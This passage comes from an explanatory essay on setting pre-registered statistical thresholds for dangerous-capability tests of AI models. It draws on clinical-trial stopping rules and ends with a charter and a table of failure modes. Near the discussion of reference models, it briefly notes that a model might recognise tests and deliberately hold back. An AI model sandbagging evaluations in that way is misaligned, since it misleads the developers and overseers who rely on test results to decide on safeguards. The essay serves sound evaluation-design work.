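Holding measures therefore start at 4 successes. A tolerable model is more likely than a dangerous one to score exactly 4, but the greater harm from a miss outweighs that. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a shortcut for finding the cutoff. The highest likelihood ratio at which a developer can do without protection is 1 divided by the product of the cost ratio and the prior odds. Here that is 1 / (20 × 1/9), or 0.45, which is between the ratios for 3 and 4 successes.

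Five successes put the probability of danger well above the break-even point, but the developer doesn't have to escalate fully yet. Holding measures can prevent most of the harm while it runs the other tasks, without the drawbacks of permanent safeguards.

About 14% of tolerable models would score 4 or more at the first look, including the 1.5% that go straight to full escalation. Of those that get only holding measures, about four in five would return to their existing safeguards after the second look. About 96% of dangerous models would have some extra protection after the first look.

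At the second look, the cutoff of 8 is slightly more cautious than these assumptions require. A model with 8 successes in 200 has a 3.8% probability of being dangerous, just below the break-even point. Raising the cutoff to 9 would reduce false alarms to 2.9% and increase misses to 1.6%, which would be slightly better under these assumptions. But the calculation assumes that the testers have drawn out everything the model can do, so the developer has some reason to keep the cutoff at 8.

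Staff don't need to do any of this arithmetic during testing. The plan for *PIONEER-Panc*, a trial of pancreatic cancer treatments, allows for a Bayesian rule that ends a treatment early if there is more than an 80% probability that its rate of serious side effects exceeds 30%. The researchers worked out beforehand that this means stopping if 5 of 10 patients, 8 of 20 or 12 of 30 have serious side effects.

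### When the assumptions are wrong

The developer should next find out how badly the rule performs if the tasks are not independent, the testers don't bring out the model's full abilities, or the prior is wrong. The expected losses in the table below are in units of one false alarm and exclude the effect of holding measures.

| Assumption changed | False alarms | Misses | Dangerous models caught at the first look | Expected loss |
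|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4% | 0.8% | 82% | 0.06 |
| Effective sample size is half the number of tasks | 16% | 3.4% | 77% | 0.21 |
| Weak elicitation hides a third of successes | 0.7% | 15% | 44% | 0.31 |
| Prior is 1% | 5.4% | 0.8% | 82% | 0.06 |
| Prior is 30% | 5.4% | 0.8% | 82% | 0.08 |

**Effective sample size.** The second row shows the results if every task has a near-copy in the same batch, so that a model passes both or fails both. Each batch of 100 is then equivalent to 50 independent tasks. Misses rise, and false alarms triple because one lucky success counts twice.

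A developer could easily make this mistake by running 50 tasks twice and counting the results as 100 independent runs. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 between repeated runs of the same coding task, so the 100 runs would provide only as much information as 51 to 63 independent ones. Results on different tasks can also be correlated. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that the tasks in a benchmark often come from only two to ten sources. If 100 tasks come equally from ten sources, a correlation of 0.11 between tasks from the same source is enough to halve the effective sample size.

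If incomplete elicitation hides a third of a dangerous model's successes, the model appears to succeed on 5.3% of tasks instead of 8%. The rule then misses 15% of dangerous models, about 20 times as many as planned. A developer who assumes elicitation was complete would also think a model that passes with 7 successes in 200 has a 0.9% probability of being dangerous, when the probability is actually 38%.

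An evaluation could realistically miss a third of a model's successes. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit repeated answers to tasks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. Compared with the first answer alone, scores rose by a factor of between 1.11 and 1.71, depending on the benchmark. Missing a third of successes corresponds to a factor of 1.5, which is within that range. Models made 90% of the gain within 3 to 14 submissions, so a developer can recover much of the loss by allowing about 15 attempts. Some loss may remain, because on a set of 71 hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, the small units of text that models read and write.

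Changing the prior doesn't alter the error rates, but it changes the probability of danger implied by a given score. With a prior of 1%, five successes at the first look imply a 2.5% probability of danger, so holding measures would start at six, where the rule already escalates fully. With a prior of 30%, three successes imply a 5.6% probability, so holding measures would start at three and apply to 32% of tolerable models.

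The share of full escalations that involve dangerous models also depends on the prior. It would be about two-thirds with a prior of 10%, but only 16% with a prior of 1%.

Elicitation matters most in this example. Getting it wrong raises the expected loss almost fivefold, while halving the effective sample size roughly triples the loss. The sample size would matter more than elicitation if a miss were less than about 12 times as bad as a false alarm.

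The developer could respond by lowering the cutoffs to 5 and 6. If a third of successes were hidden, this would reduce misses from 15% to 4%, with false alarms at about 5.5%. But if no successes were hidden, the lower cutoffs would escalate 22% of tolerable models. At the costs in the example, the change would be worthwhile only if the developer thought there was at least a 42% chance that a third of successes were hidden.

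It would be better to measure the loss, which Kaur recommends doing by trying the test procedure on a reference model known to have the dangerous ability. If testers draw out only two-thirds of what that model can do, the developer can improve the procedure or adjust the cutoffs before testing the new model. The result could still overstate how well the procedure works on the new model if that model recognises tests and holds back.

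No cutoff would make 200 tasks enough to detect a rare danger. Kaur considers a test of 520 prompts, where a dangerous model causes harm in 0.1% of cases and an acceptable one in 0.05%. A result with no harm has a likelihood ratio of 0.77, so it barely changes the probability that the model is dangerous. Here the developer should say in advance that a harmless result can't show that the model is acceptable, and specify what other evidence could.

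### A one-page charter

These decisions belong in a charter like those trial boards use. *A proposed charter for clinical trial data monitoring committees* (2005) found a consensus that it would be useful for board members, investigators and sponsors to agree on many of their roles in advance. The template in DAMOCLES's *Charter for DMCs*, from the same research group, starts with the trial's name, registration number and aims, so that nobody can later apply the charter to a different study. The developer could start its charter for the invented model in a similar way.

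| What to write before testing | Entry for the invented model |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to add a stricter cyberattack filter and limit the riskiest functions to vetted customers |
| Model | The exact version intended for release; any later version needs a new test |
| Tasks | 200 tasks from at least 50 sources, in random order; an outside organisation holds the list |
| Success | The attack step works on a fresh copy of the target system; graders don't know the running total |
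| Unit of counting | Each task counts once, however many attempts the model makes |
| Elicitation | A version that rarely refuses, 15 attempts per task, a stated token limit and a check on a reference model |
| Assumptions | 2% tolerable and 8% dangerous under this procedure; 10% prior; a miss 20 times as costly as a false alarm; reasons attached |
| Looks | After 100 and 200 tasks, on fixed dates, with no others |
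| Boundaries | Holding measures at 4 or 5 successes at the first look; full escalation at 6, or at a total of 8 at the second |
| Error rates | 5.4% false alarms and 0.8% misses, with the stress tests attached |
| Missing results | An ungraded task counts as a success until someone grades it |
| Authority | The outside organisation reports the count; a named executive applies the safeguards within 24 hours |
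| Overruling an alarm | Only for a grading error, a broken task or leaked answers, and only if a named outsider agrees |
| Deadline | The second look within 21 days of the first; if it is late, holding measures stay on |
| Standing down | Holding measures end if the total is 7 or fewer; removing full safeguards needs a new test and charter |
| Changes | A dated public log; for a model already in testing, the developer applies both the old and new rules and reports both results |

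The unit of counting can determine what a result means. According to Kaur, Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts to its Claude 2 model had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, but the report didn't say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers therefore couldn't calculate the rate per response, which is closer than the rate per prompt to what users experience.

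Anthropic objects that AI is changing too fast for such detail. That is a good argument against naming 200 tasks in a policy meant to last for years, but a much weaker one against a charter written for one model a few weeks before testing. The developer can write better tasks for the next model, as long as it doesn't change the current test.

A fixed limit also keeps a company from becoming more tolerant of risk as a release approaches. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes this point about the European Union's Code of Practice, which lets companies choose their own limits but requires them to do so in advance.

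### How such rules fail

A charter makes departures from the plan easier to notice, though some departures are reasonable. In a review of its policy's first year, Anthropic disclosed that it had replaced the placeholder tasks the policy named for testing whether a model could work on its own. It believed the new tasks measured the same ability better. Outsiders could ask about the change because the policy had named the original tasks.

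In *Phase 2 trial of palbociclib and ganitumab*, Shulman, Merriam and colleagues (2023) describe changing a stopping threshold after it was met. They were testing two drugs together in patients with Ewing sarcoma, a rare cancer, and planned to stop if two of the first nine patients had certain severe side effects early in treatment. After two patients did, the researchers lowered the dose of one drug and adopted a new rule that required three cases in 12 patients. Two of the next eight patients then had such side effects, which would have met the old threshold but did not meet the new one. The lower dose was a good reason to continue, but not obviously a reason to accept more side effects. The researchers published both rules, so readers can judge the decision.

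A rule can also fail because the harm appears too late. *Stereotactic Body Radiation Therapy for Prostate Cancer* (Kim, Straka and colleagues, 2014) reports a trial of high-dose radiation with a rule much like the one above. The researchers would consider stopping if 6 of the first 12 patients, 7 of 24 or 8 of 36 had unacceptable side effects, and they made each check once the patients had completed 90 days of follow-up. Five of the 47 men had severe rectal injuries, too few to reach any of these boundaries on their own, and a sixth case came later. Most of the injuries appeared or persisted at least 270 days after treatment began. An AI developer has the same problem if it makes a check before its graders have finished or its monitors have had time to discover misuse.

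| Failure | What it does to the invented rule | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Added looks | Repeating the whole test after an alarm, and accepting a pass, doubles misses from 0.8% to 1.5% | Computing records contain more test runs than the charter allows |
| Swapped benchmarks | The stated error rates no longer apply | The tasks in the results differ from the list the outside organisation holds |
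| A redefined threshold | A score that should trigger escalation no longer does | The date of the change is later than the first results, and the old rule gives a different answer |
| Late reports | The count is too low on the day of the decision | The count for a finished look keeps rising |
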